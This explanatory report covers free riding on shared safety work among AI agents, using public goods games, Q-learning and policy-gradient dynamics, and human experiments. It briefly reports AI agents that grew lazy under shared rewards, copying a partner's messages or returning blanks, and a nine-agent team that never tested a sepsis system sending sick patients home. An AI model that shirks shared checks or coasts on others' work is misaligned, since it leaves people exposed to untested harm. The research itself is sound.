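# When AI agents contribute to a shared safety goal: learning rules, visibility and group size

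## The contribution problem and why safety is an instance of it

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and often using tools such as a code editor. Developers now assign several agents to one job, which usually includes work that benefits the whole group no matter who does it, such as testing the finished product, reviewing what another agent wrote, or reporting a fault. The agent that does this work spends time and effort on it, but the others get the same safe product. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Free riding means taking the shared benefit while contributing less than the group would want.

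People face the same problem with street lighting, fisheries and vaccination. Economists have long studied it in the laboratory with the public goods game, which reduces it to one decision and one formula. Researchers have since run the game with AI agents as the players.

### The linear public goods game

Each of N agents starts with an endowment e, a stock of tokens or effort. Agent i puts an amount c_i into a common pot and keeps the rest. The rules multiply the pot by a factor r and divide the result equally among all N agents, including those who put nothing in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used this standard payoff in a study of language models as players. With m standing for r/N, it reads:

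payoff of agent i = e − c_i + m × (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N)

When an agent moves one unit from its private stock into the pot, it loses 1 and gets back m, its own return. Every other agent also gains m, so the group receives N × m, which is r. The dilemma exists when m is below 1 and r is above 1, because contributing then benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. If r falls below 1, the group gets back less than the agent put in, and nobody should contribute. If m rises above 1, even a wholly selfish agent does best by contributing. *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) sets up five-agent games on both sides of m = 1, with an own return of 0.9 in one game and 1.1 in the other.

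For example, if four agents each have an endowment of 10 and r = 1.6, then m = 0.4. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 40 and each agent gets 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps its 10. If three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the pot holds 30 and each agent gets 12 from it. The three contributors end with 12, while the free rider ends with 22 because it also kept its 10. The table gives one agent's payoff for every number of full contributors among the other three.

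| Other agents contributing all 10 | Payoff if the agent contributes 10 | Payoff if it keeps 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

An agent that keeps everything earns 6 more in every row, because it saves 10 and gives up only 4. In a single round, a selfish agent therefore doesn't need to guess what the others will do. The game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, is for everyone to contribute nothing. Yet all four agents would be better off if they all contributed fully, since each would get 16 instead of 10. A free rider gains 6, but the other three lose 4 each, or 12 in total.

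The same r gives a weaker incentive to contribute in a larger group because the pot is split among more players. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used a factor of 1.6, but with seven players, so a player gets back only about 0.23 of each unit it contributes when all seven share one pot. They counted a player as a free rider if it contributed a quarter of its endowment or less. Any such cut-off is a convention, since the formula has no threshold at which a low contribution becomes free riding.

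### Nine agents and a system to test

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a team of nine agents that build one piece of software. A manager divides the work into eight modules and assigns one to each of eight coders. In one task, the software decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and which to discharge. A coder can stop after finishing its own module, or it can contribute to safety by spending effort to run the assembled system on patient records and check whether it sends sick people home. Every coder is technically able to do this because all nine agents share a workspace and can run commands in it.

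Turning the case into a public goods game requires adding payoffs, which the real team did not have. Suppose each agent has 10 units of effort to spare. Each unit spent polishing its own module adds 1 to its own score, and each unit spent testing the whole system adds 0.2 to the score of all nine agents. Then m is 0.2 and r is 1.8. Each agent scores 18 if all nine test and 10 if none do. If one agent polishes its module while the other eight test, it scores 26 and the testers score 16 each.

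Safety work poses a contribution problem only when it benefits agents that did not do it and the agent that does it bears the burden. Testing the assembled system, reviewing another coder's module and reporting a fault outside one's own module all meet both conditions. The checks a coder runs to get its own module accepted are mostly private, since it would run them for its own sake. They also benefit the other coders to some extent, because a bug in one module can bring down the rest.

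Computer security illustrates the boundary. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore repeat an observation about antivirus software from around 2000, when a typical virus used the infected machine to attack a company's website. A consumer might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own hard disk, but might not pay it to stop an attack on someone else. The product and price are the same, but the benefit goes to a different person. Anderson and Moore also distinguish between kinds of work within a software project. Vulnerability testing may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as in the linear game, while a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, which calls for a different formula.

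The idea that reliability is a public good is older than AI teams. Varian built the model in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with teams of programmers and system administrators in mind. He gave each agent a value for a working system and a cost for each unit of effort. He found that when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, agents who choose for themselves always supply less than the optimal amount.

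### Agents that learn and agents that read

One of the two kinds of AI agent in this research is the reinforcement learning agent, which starts with little or no knowledge of the game. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and repeats actions that earned high rewards more often than those that earned low ones. It does not need to know the payoff formula, and it learns whether to free ride from the rewards.

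A language-model agent is built around a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text to produce text and then train further to follow instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues describe each of their agents by its underlying model, role, tools, starting tasks and the other agents it can reach. A language-model agent can read the rules before its first move. In the games that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran, each model received the written rules, its own record over the last five rounds and anonymous data on the other players, but it could not talk to them. The instructions included no goal and no guidance on what a player ought to do. The model's parameters stayed the same during play, so any change in its behavior between rounds came from the text it received.

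The two kinds of agent overlap, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The difference still matters, because a simple learner has to discover the advantage of free riding by trial and error, while a language model may work it out from the rules, or may already tend to cooperate because of its earlier training.

### Three reasons for contributing too little

If the nine agents deliver a system that nobody tested, we cannot tell why from the result alone. There are at least three possible causes, and they need different remedies.

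The agents' rewards may favour free riding, which is the dilemma of the linear game. This would arise in the running case if a developer trained every coder on the score of its own module. The agents need not be malicious or badly made. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) draws on game theory to point out that an agent which optimises for itself, without considering how others will act, can leave everyone worse off, including itself. It concludes that making each model safe separately is not enough to make a group of them safe.

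The cause may instead be unclear credit, where the agents share one reward and none can learn what its own effort did. If each of the four agents receives the average of the four payoffs, a full contribution raises every agent's reward by 1.5, whatever the others do, so an agent no longer gains by holding back. But an agent that keeps its 10 while the other three contribute still receives 14.5. That is well above the 10 it would get if nobody contributed, and the reward alone doesn't show that contributing would have raised it to 16. The other three agents can also move its reward by up to 4.5 between them, which easily hides its own effect of 1.5. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes this effect in agents used for safety testing, where badly behaving agents under one global reward collect rewards that the others earned.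 *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that this can make some agents complacent over time, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

Language models can develop the same fault. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents solving mathematics problems, in which one agent planned and the other carried out the steps. The pair was rewarded only for the final answer. After training, the second agent often just copied or summarised the planner's messages, and sometimes returned blanks. Its measured influence on the next step had shrunk, and the pair's score on a standard set of problems had fallen from 75.0 to 74.4. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the laziness to a term in the training formula that favours exchanges with fewer turns, so unclear credit is not the only cause. Removing that term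 reduced the problem but did not end it.

Finally, the instructions or roles may assign the shared task to nobody, even though no agent would lose by doing it. The agents in the team that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had no conflicting goals, and all ran on the same model, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. The manager split the job into eight modules, none of which included checking whether the assembled system was safe. Developers usually want agents to keep to their own module, since an agent that interferes outside its assigned work can also cause harm. Srinivasan and colleagues compare the outcome to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies for when members of a group fail to act on a problem that each would have acted on alone.

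Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make a coarser distinction. They use "conflict" for failures to cooperate among agents with partly different goals, including when rewards favour free riding, and "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same goal. They list credit assignment under miscoordination, and unassigned work fits there as well. They expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but conflict may get worse because more capable agents can pursue their own advantage more effectively. The forecast about miscoordination has not held up well so far, since the safety gap between a team and a single agent showed no clear tendency to shrink with capability across the five models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

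Each cause needs a different remedy. Raising a coder's own return from testing does little if the coder would have tested the system had anyone asked. Appointing a tester does not help for long if training lowers the tester's score for every hour it spends away from its own module. A team with unclear credit already has the right reward but needs better information about who earned it.

### How far the game carries over to safety work

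Results from public goods games apply to safety work only to the extent that the payoffs match, and they may differ in several ways.

The game and the sepsis task differ in who benefits. In the game, contributors receive a share of what they produce, while in the sepsis task the benefit of a good test goes to patients. If no part of the coders' rewards depends on those patients, each coder's own return from testing is zero, and so is the return to the nine agents together. This is worse than the dilemma, because even a fully cooperative team would gain no reward from testing. A developer can create a public goods game by tying part of each agent's reward to how the whole system performs, and the size of that part sets m.

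Another difference is that a player in the game gives up each token it contributes, whereas a language-model agent at work often has no running score, and the operator pays for the computing time. If an agent loses nothing by making an effort, the payoff formula gives it no reason to free ride, so a failure to test must have some other explanation.

A low safety score also does not necessarily mean a low contribution. The sepsis team had a second goal, to keep average costs at or below $1,000 per patient, and the data made it impossible to reach both. A classifier can look safer just by treating more people, at $4,000 each. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also checked the agents' transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the assembled system, found harm and tried to fix it. Those records are a closer measure of contribution than the score.

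The last difference is that the formula is linear. In the linear game, each unit contributed is worth as much as the one before, so the group does best when everyone contributes everything. But a software team that spent all its time on testing would produce no software, and the hundredth test usually finds less than the first. Varian's model allows for such diminishing returns, and its equilibrium includes some effort. Typically the agent with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the rest free ride. The group would do best if the agent with the lowest cost of effort did all the work, but that may not be the agent who does it in equilibrium.

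## Agents that learn only from their own reward

A selfish agent that understands the linear game contributes nothing when m is below 1. An own-reward learner adjusts its behaviour using only the reward it receives, so whether it ends up free riding depends on how it turns past rewards into choices. Much of the research on this question uses Q-learning, a rule that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and favours actions with higher estimates. In one set of simulations by Mintz and Fu, Q-learning agents contributed about 85% of the time, even though any one of them would have earned slightly more per round by free riding.

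### How a Q-learning agent updates and chooses

Suppose that in each round an agent either contributes one unit or free rides by contributing nothing. Mintz and Fu use the simplest version of Q-learning, in which the agent stores one estimate of what contributing is worth and another of what free riding is worth. Researchers call this version stateless because the agent's choice cannot depend on the situation, such as what the others did in the last round.

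After each round, the agent updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × the higher of the two estimates)

The estimate for the other action stays as it was, however long ago the agent last tried it.

The learning rate α determines how much one round changes the agent's estimate for an action. With α = 0.1, the new estimate is 90% old estimate and 10% new experience. With α = 1, the estimate reflects only the last time the agent took that action.

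The discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. An action that yields a reward of 2 in every round has an estimated long-run value of 2 when γ = 0 and 20 when γ = 0.9. A higher γ mainly makes a stateless learner's estimates larger. The learner gains little from looking ahead because it cannot represent how its current action affects later rounds.

The agent then chooses at random, with odds that depend on the estimates. Under the Boltzmann rule, which Mintz and Fu use,

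probability of contributing = 1 / (1 + exp(−(estimate for contributing − estimate for free riding) / T))

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. If the agent's reward estimate is 1 higher for contributing than for not contributing, it contributes 88% of the time at T = 0.5 and 55% of the time at T = 5. As T approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. T has the same units as the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as halving T.

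### The resting point of the linear game

Mintz and Fu also describe learning with a differential equation, which replaces the random variation between rounds with averages. They set γ to 0 and assume that every step moves each of the two estimates a fraction α of the way towards the average reward for its action, given how the other agents currently behave.

Let x be the probability of contributing. Rearranging the choice rule gives

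T × ln(x/(1 − x)) = estimate for contributing − estimate for free riding

The gap on the right moves towards the true difference in average reward. In the linear game that difference is always m − 1, whatever the others do. So the gap changes at the rate α × (m − 1 − gap). Substituting T × ln(x/(1 − x)) for the gap, and using the fact that ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate (dx/dt) / (x(1 − x)), gives

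dx/dt = (α/T) × x(1 − x) × [m − 1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The factor α/T affects only the speed. Measuring time in units of T/α removes it:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[m − 1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

When m is below 1, the term m − 1 pushes the agent towards free riding. The term with T pulls it back towards choosing each action half the time. The two cancel at

x = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − m)/T))

x rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above it, so an agent that starts with any probability strictly between 0 and 1 ends up at this value. The table gives the resting point for several own returns. The first return is from the running example with nine coders, and the second is from the four-player game.

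| Own return m | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 17% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.2% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 45% | 48% |
| 1.1 | 73% | 55% | 52% |

When m is below 1, the resting point is always under 50%, and the agents contribute only because their choices are partly random. A developer who made the coders less random, for instance to get more reliable work from them, would also remove most of their testing. Since m is r/N, a larger group with the same r has a lower resting point. The learning rate does not appear in the formula, so by this formula fast and slow learners should end up contributing equally often.

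### Contributions of 85% when free riding pays more

The simulations produced a different result. For both of their linear games, Mintz and Fu ran groups of five agents at T = 0.5 for 500 rounds, repeated this 100 times, and varied α and γ between zero and one. The games' factors, 0.9 and 1.1, are values of m, not r, because the reward function already includes the division by N. At m = 0.9, if all five agents contribute 1, each receives 4.5, a net reward of 3.5. If only one agent doesn't contribute, it receives 3.6.

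In the game with m = 0.9, agents contributed about 85% of the time when the learning rate was high and the discount factor low, compared with 45% from the formula. In the game with m = 1.1, where contributing earns a slightly higher reward, agents contributed about as often over a wider range of learning rates. The formula gives 55% for this game.

Mintz and Fu explain the similarity between the two games by noting that an agent's payoff depends mostly on what the others do. At m = 0.9, an agent's own choice changes its reward by 0.1, while the other four can change it by up to 3.6. This explains why an agent has trouble detecting the advantage of free riding, but not the 85% contribution rate, because an agent that could not tell the two actions apart would contribute half the time. Something must have pushed the estimates in favour of contributing.

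They also caution that their equation loses information by averaging over all possible interactions, and that simulated agents with the same temperature can diverge because of their first few actions. They do not claim that fast learning and a low discount factor promote contributions in general, and they expect the opposite settings may work better in other games.

Mintz and Fu reported in a 2023 conference talk, *An evolutionary approach to Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that an earlier version of the model was much less sensitive, with most of its parameters having little effect on the results. That model drew groups from a larger population and sometimes replaced agents that earned little, so its agents did not keep the same partners for 500 rounds. The 2024 paper is a preprint, and its 85% figure comes from a single temperature and group size.

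### How outdated estimates can sustain contributions

The table shows how estimates can come to favour contributing. It follows two of the five agents, A and B, through one possible sequence of rounds in which the other three always contribute. The sequence is this report's own reconstruction from the payoffs, as Mintz and Fu do not give the starting estimates for their simulations. It uses m = 0.9, T = 0.5, α = 1 and γ = 0. Every estimate starts at 0, and with these settings it then equals the reward from the last time the agent took that action.

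| Round | Who free rides | A's estimates: contribute / free ride | A's chance of contributing next | B's estimates: contribute / free ride | B's chance of contributing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 / 0 | 50% | 0 / 0 | 50% |
| 1 | nobody | 3.5 / 0 | 99.9% | 3.5 / 0 | 99.9% |
| 2 | A | 3.5 / 3.6 | 45% | 2.6 / 0 | 99.5% |
| 3 | A and B | 3.5 / 2.7 | 83% | 2.6 / 2.7 | 45% |
| 4 | nobody | 3.5 / 2.7 | 83% | 3.5 / 2.7 | 83% |

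In round 2, A tries free riding alone, earns 3.6 and becomes slightly more likely to free ride than to contribute. In round 3, B free rides too, and both get 2.7 because only three agents contribute. A's estimate for free riding drops to 2.7, but its estimate for contributing is still the 3.5 from round 1, when everyone contributed. A now estimates that contributing is better by 0.8. If it had both rewards for the same round, it would estimate that free riding is better by 0.1. The error arises because A's two estimates come from rounds in which the others behaved differently.

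The effect is largest after a round in which all five agents free ride. Everyone earns 0, so their estimates for free riding fall to 0, while their estimates for contributing stay the same. If those estimates are 3.5, each agent contributes with 99.9% probability in the next round. The group then contributes fully for about 220 rounds on average before anyone tries free riding again.

Universal free riding cannot last like this. The lowest reward an agent can receive for contributing is −0.1, which it gets when it contributes alone. After a round in which everyone earned 0, each agent therefore has at least a 45% chance of contributing, and the chance that all five free ride again is at most about 5%. This asymmetry may explain why the simulated contributions are so far above the resting point, but it does not by itself produce the 85% figure.

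Old estimates can also keep an individual agent from contributing. If only two agents contribute in the first round, the three free riders each earn 1.8 but their estimates for contributing stay at 0, so each has only a 3% chance of contributing in the next round. The 85% must average over histories of both types.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed the same mechanism mathematically in a two-player game. They were interested in pricing software that learns to keep prices high without any agreement, but their main example is a public goods game. Each player starts with $2 and either keeps it or invests it in a pool, which grows by a factor between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. m is therefore half that factor, between 0.5 and 1.

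Banchio and Mantegazza's agents follow an ε-greedy rule, picking an action at random with probability ε and otherwise taking the one with the higher estimate. In simulations with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the pair settled on free riding only when m was low. When m was high, they contributed most of the time, with irregular interruptions. One agent would discover that free riding earned more, the other would follow, and the estimate for free riding would fall quickly because both were doing it. They now rarely contributed, so their estimates for contributing stayed near the old, high level, and both soon started contributing again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents could not have been punishing each other, because they had no memory of what the other player did.

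The coupling disappears when the agents explore enough. For two agents with identical starting estimates and very small learning steps, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that free riding is the only stable outcome once ε reaches 1 − √((1 − m)/m). This threshold, written here in terms of m instead of their growth factor, is about 0.18 for m = 0.6 and 0.67 for m = 0.9. Below it, the pair settles on either free riding or a mixture in which both contribute at least half the time, depending on the starting estimates.

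The proof concerns very small steps, so this result does not require a high learning rate. It probably differs from the equation for the Boltzmann rule because the agents choose differently. An ε-greedy agent switches abruptly when one estimate overtakes the other, so a small drop in the value of free riding can change its behaviour completely. Under the Boltzmann rule, a small change in the estimates changes behaviour only slightly, and slow learners have time to bring both estimates up to date.

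Banchio and Mantegazza also find that the coupling disappears if an agent updates the estimates of all its actions at the same speed. The agent then learns to avoid any action that is always worse than another, so in this game it learns to free ride. The resting-point formula also assumes equal updating, so it leaves out the source of the extra contributions. A developer can also end the coupling by giving agents enough feedback about what their other actions would have earned, but the nine coders would then test less. Contributions that depend on agents misjudging their own interests are likely to shrink as the agents get better at learning.

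Outdated estimates do not always sustain contributions for long. *Learned Collusion* (2023) examines pairs of similar Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does best by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. More experimentation or faster learning helped pairs escape from long phases of defection, but it also made cooperation break down sooner. Disorganised phases followed, in which one or both players defected. These lasted long enough to lower the estimates, and the pair returned to a long phase of defection.

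### Starting values, length of training and exploration

Mintz and Fu simulated 500 rounds, which may be too few for slow learners to move away from their starting estimates. An agent that takes each action half the time updates each estimate about 250 times. After that many updates, almost nothing of the starting value remains with α = 0.1, but it still makes up 8% of the estimate with α = 0.01 and 78% with α = 0.001. Results for the slowest learners therefore partly reflect where the agents started.

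A high discount factor can make an agent keep repeating an early choice. Mintz and Fu warn that agents may settle on a strategy too early if rewards are large relative to the discount rate and temperature. Suppose an agent free rides from the start and earns 1.8 every round. With γ = 0.9, its estimate for free riding rises towards 18, while its estimate for contributing stays at 0. At T = 0.5, it would then almost never contribute. This may be why contributions were highest at low discount factors.

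Banchio and Mantegazza instead started both actions with estimates above anything the agents could earn. Whichever action an agent tries first earns less than its estimate, so the agent tries the other. This ensures early experience with both actions, but the experimenter chooses the starting values, and their proof shows that the starting point can decide the outcome.

Learned behaviour does not necessarily settle with more training. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, simulated 640 Q-learners on a ring of 64 patches. 448 of the agents always produced a shared resource and the other 192 never did. The agents learned only where to move, and each received its own payoff. After about 80,000 decisions per agent, some combinations of learning rates produced bands of agents that travelled around the ring together. With further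 training, the combinations that produced these bands changed. These agents distinguish 729 situations, so they have far more to learn than a stateless agent with two estimates, but the result suggests that contribution rates measured after 500 rounds could still change.

The same experiment shows that own-reward learning can harm a group even when no agent can reduce its contribution. Producers learned to crowd around rich patches, which increased everyone's losses from crowding without producing more of the resource. Total welfare was 2,199 when all agents moved at random. It fell to 1,977 when producers and non-producers learned at the same rate, and to 1,599 when only the non-producers' rate was cut to a quarter of that. Zhang and Zhao kept the learning rule and recovered much of the loss by changing only the reward, adding a penalty during training for the crowding each agent imposed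 on others.

Exploration has a less regular effect. Mintz and Fu measured contributions after 1,000 rounds, averaged over 20 runs, at different temperatures. As temperature increased, contributions first rose and then fell to 50% as the agents' choices became random. The resting-point formula cannot produce this pattern in a linear game, because the predicted contribution rate rises steadily towards 50% with temperature when m is below 1 and falls steadily towards 50% when m is above 1.

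Outdated estimates could account for the peak. At a low temperature, agents rarely retry an action that once went badly, so their later choices depend heavily on early luck. In the reconstruction's group where everyone contributes and every estimate for free riding is 0, nobody tries free riding for an average of about 240,000 rounds at T = 0.25, 220 rounds at T = 0.5, and only 7 rounds at T = 1. But a low temperature also preserves a bad start. A moderate temperature gives agents a chance to leave a bad pattern without making their choices close to random.

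*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that an intermediate level of exploration worked best, though for a different reason. The study used a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' choices change the environment, so that widespread defection destroys a prosperous state. Moderate exploration weakened strong preferences for defection, which helped preserve the prosperous state and made cooperation more valuable. If the agents cared enough about the future, moderate exploration could lead them to cooperate from any starting point.

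Moderate exploration is not always best, however. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation was most vulnerable at intermediate exploration rates among Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours.

### When agents remember the last round

The settings that raised contributions for Mintz and Fu tend to lower them when agents can take the previous round into account. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) let two Q-learners remember both players' moves from the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was associated with a small learning rate (α), a low exploration rate and a high weight on future rewards (γ). *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), in which agents also respond to reputation, finds cooperation only when α is small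 and γ is large.

Memory changes the effect of the discount factor γ. If the other player reacts to what an agent did in the last round, defecting now can lower the agent's reward later, and a high γ lets the agent take that loss into account. A small α helps because the agent has to average over many rounds to learn how the other player tends to react. In a stateless learner, γ does not capture this later loss, and in the reconstruction above, estimates from single rounds stay in place because learning is fast.

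The learning rate can even have opposite effects within a single model. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), where agents observe neighbourhoods of different sizes, raising the learning rate reduced cooperation when the neighbourhoods were small but increased it when they were large. Agents with large neighbourhoods must distinguish many more situations and meet each one less often, so they benefit from learning quickly from the little experience they have. The discount factor had a stronger and simpler effect, and at 0.7 or below cooperation was negligible for every neighbourhood size.

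In other models, the effect of these settings ranges from large to very small. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models developers who decide whether to build trustworthy AI and users who decide whether to pay for monitoring. With α = 0.05 and an exploration rate of 0.1, 56% of developers still cooperated when monitoring cost 2. At α = 0.2, cooperation had already collapsed at a cost of 1.5. In *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026), the share of cooperating firms stayed between about 80% and 84% for all learning and exploration rates. The rates may have mattered so little because the firms use Q-learning to choose how to make decisions, not whether to cooperate.

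Critics have questioned whether Q-learners cooperate only because of how researchers schedule exploration. Many simulations gradually reduce exploration to zero, which locks the agents into whatever pattern they are in at the time. Meylahn and Schäfer tested this in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) by keeping both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant in a prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory. Agents never settle permanently under these conditions, so the researchers measured the share of time they spent on cooperative strategies.

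Cooperation could still dominate, and the most important cooperative strategy was "win-stay, lose-shift", under which a player cooperates after a round in which both players made the same choice and defects after any other. Meylahn and Schäfer compared how firmly agents hold to this strategy and to constant defection by measuring the gap between an agent's estimates for the better and the worse action. When the gap is small, a run of unusual rewards can easily reverse the agent's ranking of the two actions and move it to another strategy. A boundary based on this comparison predicted well which settings would produce cooperation, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

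Mintz and Fu also kept the temperature constant, so fading exploration cannot explain their 85%. But the stability Meylahn and Schäfer describe depends on each agent responding to the other's last move, which a stateless agent cannot do.

### Policy-gradient learners

Developers of larger AI systems often use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly instead of deriving it from stored estimates. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) sets out one of the simplest, called REINFORCE. After each round, the agent makes the action it took more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Applied to a single round of the linear game, the rule changes the probability of contributing by an average of

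2α × x²(1 − x)²(m − 1)

for small α. This is negative whenever m is below 1, and it has no term that pulls the agent back towards 50%. On average, such agents drift towards contributing nothing, though more and more slowly as x approaches zero.

REINFORCE keeps no estimate that could become outdated, but chance can still distort what it learns. When all five agents contribute at m = 0.9, each receives 3.5 and becomes more likely to contribute again, although it would have earned 3.6 by free riding. The slightly higher reward for free riding shifts agents toward it only over many small steps. With large steps, early chance outcomes could lock the group into either contributing or free riding.

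Many practical systems combine the two approaches. In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor adjusts the probability of choosing it. Developers often add a bonus for varied choices, and the bonus's weight acts much like a temperature. Geng and colleagues derived the dynamics of such learners when the critic learns much faster than the actor, which keeps the critic's estimates current. In the linear game, their equation reduces to the one derived above, with the bonus's weight in place of T. An actor-critic agent with accurate estimates and a bonus weight of 0.5 would also settle at 45% when m = 0.9.

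Differences between agents can change this outcome if the agents react to each other. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), each agent in a population played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and followed the gradient of its own payoff. When all the agents learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied, they settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection, and earned nearly the highest payoffs the group could reach. An isolated pair still ended in mutual defection, so the result depends on having a population as well as varied learning rates.

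In *PPO-ACT*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied proximal policy optimisation to the public goods game. This more advanced policy-gradient method limits how much a single update can change an agent's behaviour. The agents sit on a grid and play in overlapping groups of five, and each receives only its own payoff. Yang and colleagues report that cooperation emerged at lower values of r than with Q-learning or imitation, and that it could emerge even when every agent started as a free rider.

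That result does not isolate the effect of the learning rule. The agents trained with a high r before moving to a low one, so they were already used to contributing when the harder game began. They also shared one neural network and could see their neighbours' contributions, whereas each stateless Q-learner based its choices only on its own two estimates.

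## What agents can see of each other's actions and payoffs

The Q-learners that contributed 85% of the time saw only their own rewards. Developers can easily give agents more information. A shared workspace like the one in the sepsis project can show each coder who has tested the assembled system, and a dashboard can show every agent's score. An agent may also know or guess how the others learn.

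More information can raise or lower contributions, depending on what it shows. In experiments with people, group members tend to contribute slightly more when they can see what each member contributed. Seeing what each member earned tends to lower contributions, and by a larger amount.

### An agent's own reward

An agent that knows the payoff formula can work out the size of the pot from its own reward:

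total contributed = (own payoff − e + own contribution) / m

In the four-player game, an agent that contributes 10 and receives 12 can work out that the pot held 30, so the others contributed 20 between them, but it can't tell which of them contributed less. A stateless Q-learner can't even work out the total, because it doesn't know the payoff formula.

People in laboratory experiments usually know the payoff formula because the experimenters explain it, but many seem to learn from their earnings anyway. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) put 616 participants in Lausanne into groups of four and varied only what they saw after each of nine rounds. Each person had 20 units per round and got back 0.4 units for every unit they contributed. Feedback on contributions showed either each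 person's choice or the group average, and nobody saw what the others earned.

| Feedback after each round | Groups | Change in contributions per round (percentage points) | Groups with a statistically clear decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about −1.0 | 24% |
| Group members' contributions | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about −3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the endowment among people who saw their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. Contributions fell about 1.5 points per round faster when people saw both contributions and earnings than when they saw contributions alone, even though anyone who understood the game could calculate their earnings from the contributions.

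Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that most participants were self-interested but confused, and learned from their earnings that contributing was unprofitable. Before the main game, everyone played one round with computers that chose at random. In that round, 82% of participants contributed something, although no person could benefit from it, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. After the game, only 25% knew that the most profitable choice in a single round does not depend on what the others do.

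The main rival to the learning explanation is that people contribute more when others have contributed more (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020, *The stability of conditional cooperation*). On this account, contributions decline because these conditional cooperators find that others give less than they had hoped. The Lausanne results are weaker evidence against conditional cooperation than for learning. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw contributions than in groups that saw nothing. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a difference of about two points. In addition, 28% of those asked about their motives said they had tried to avoid unequal outcomes.

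Other experiments suggest that people learn from their own earnings. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that participants moved towards the most profitable choice even when they played with computers that chose at random, when they played in groups of 12, or when their own return was 0.8. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that information about their own payoffs made people in a competitive setting less cooperative in the long run.

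The Lausanne participants moved towards free riding more reliably than Mintz and Fu's simulated Q-learners, but free riding was also easier for them to learn because the other players' choices did less to hide the effect of their own. A participant earned 12 units more by keeping everything than by contributing everything, and the other three could change that participant's earnings by up to 24 units, or twice as much. In the simulated game with m = 0.9, the others could change an agent's reward by 36 times as much as its own choice did.

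### Others' contributions

An agent that sees contributions can learn how the others respond to its actions. Suppose a Q-learner in the four-player game keeps separate estimates for each possible number of contributors in the last round, counting itself, and the other three contribute 10 each, but only after a round in which all four did. With γ = 0.9, the long-run values of the agent's two actions are as follows.

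| Contributors in the last round | Value of contributing | Value of free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 112 |
| 3 or fewer | 94 | 100 |

After a round of full contributions, an agent that keeps contributing earns 16 in every round, which is worth 160. If it free rides, it earns 22 once, but the others then stop contributing and it earns 10 in each later round. After any other round, the others contribute nothing. An agent that contributed alone would earn 4 instead of 10, and the others would still not contribute again.

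The agent therefore learns to contribute when everyone contributed last time and to free ride otherwise. This conditional cooperation arises from own-reward learning without any built-in concern for fairness, but it requires the agent to value future rewards. With γ = 0, the agent would always free ride, because free riding gives the higher immediate reward in both cases (22 rather than 16, and 10 rather than 4). In this example, contributing is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5.

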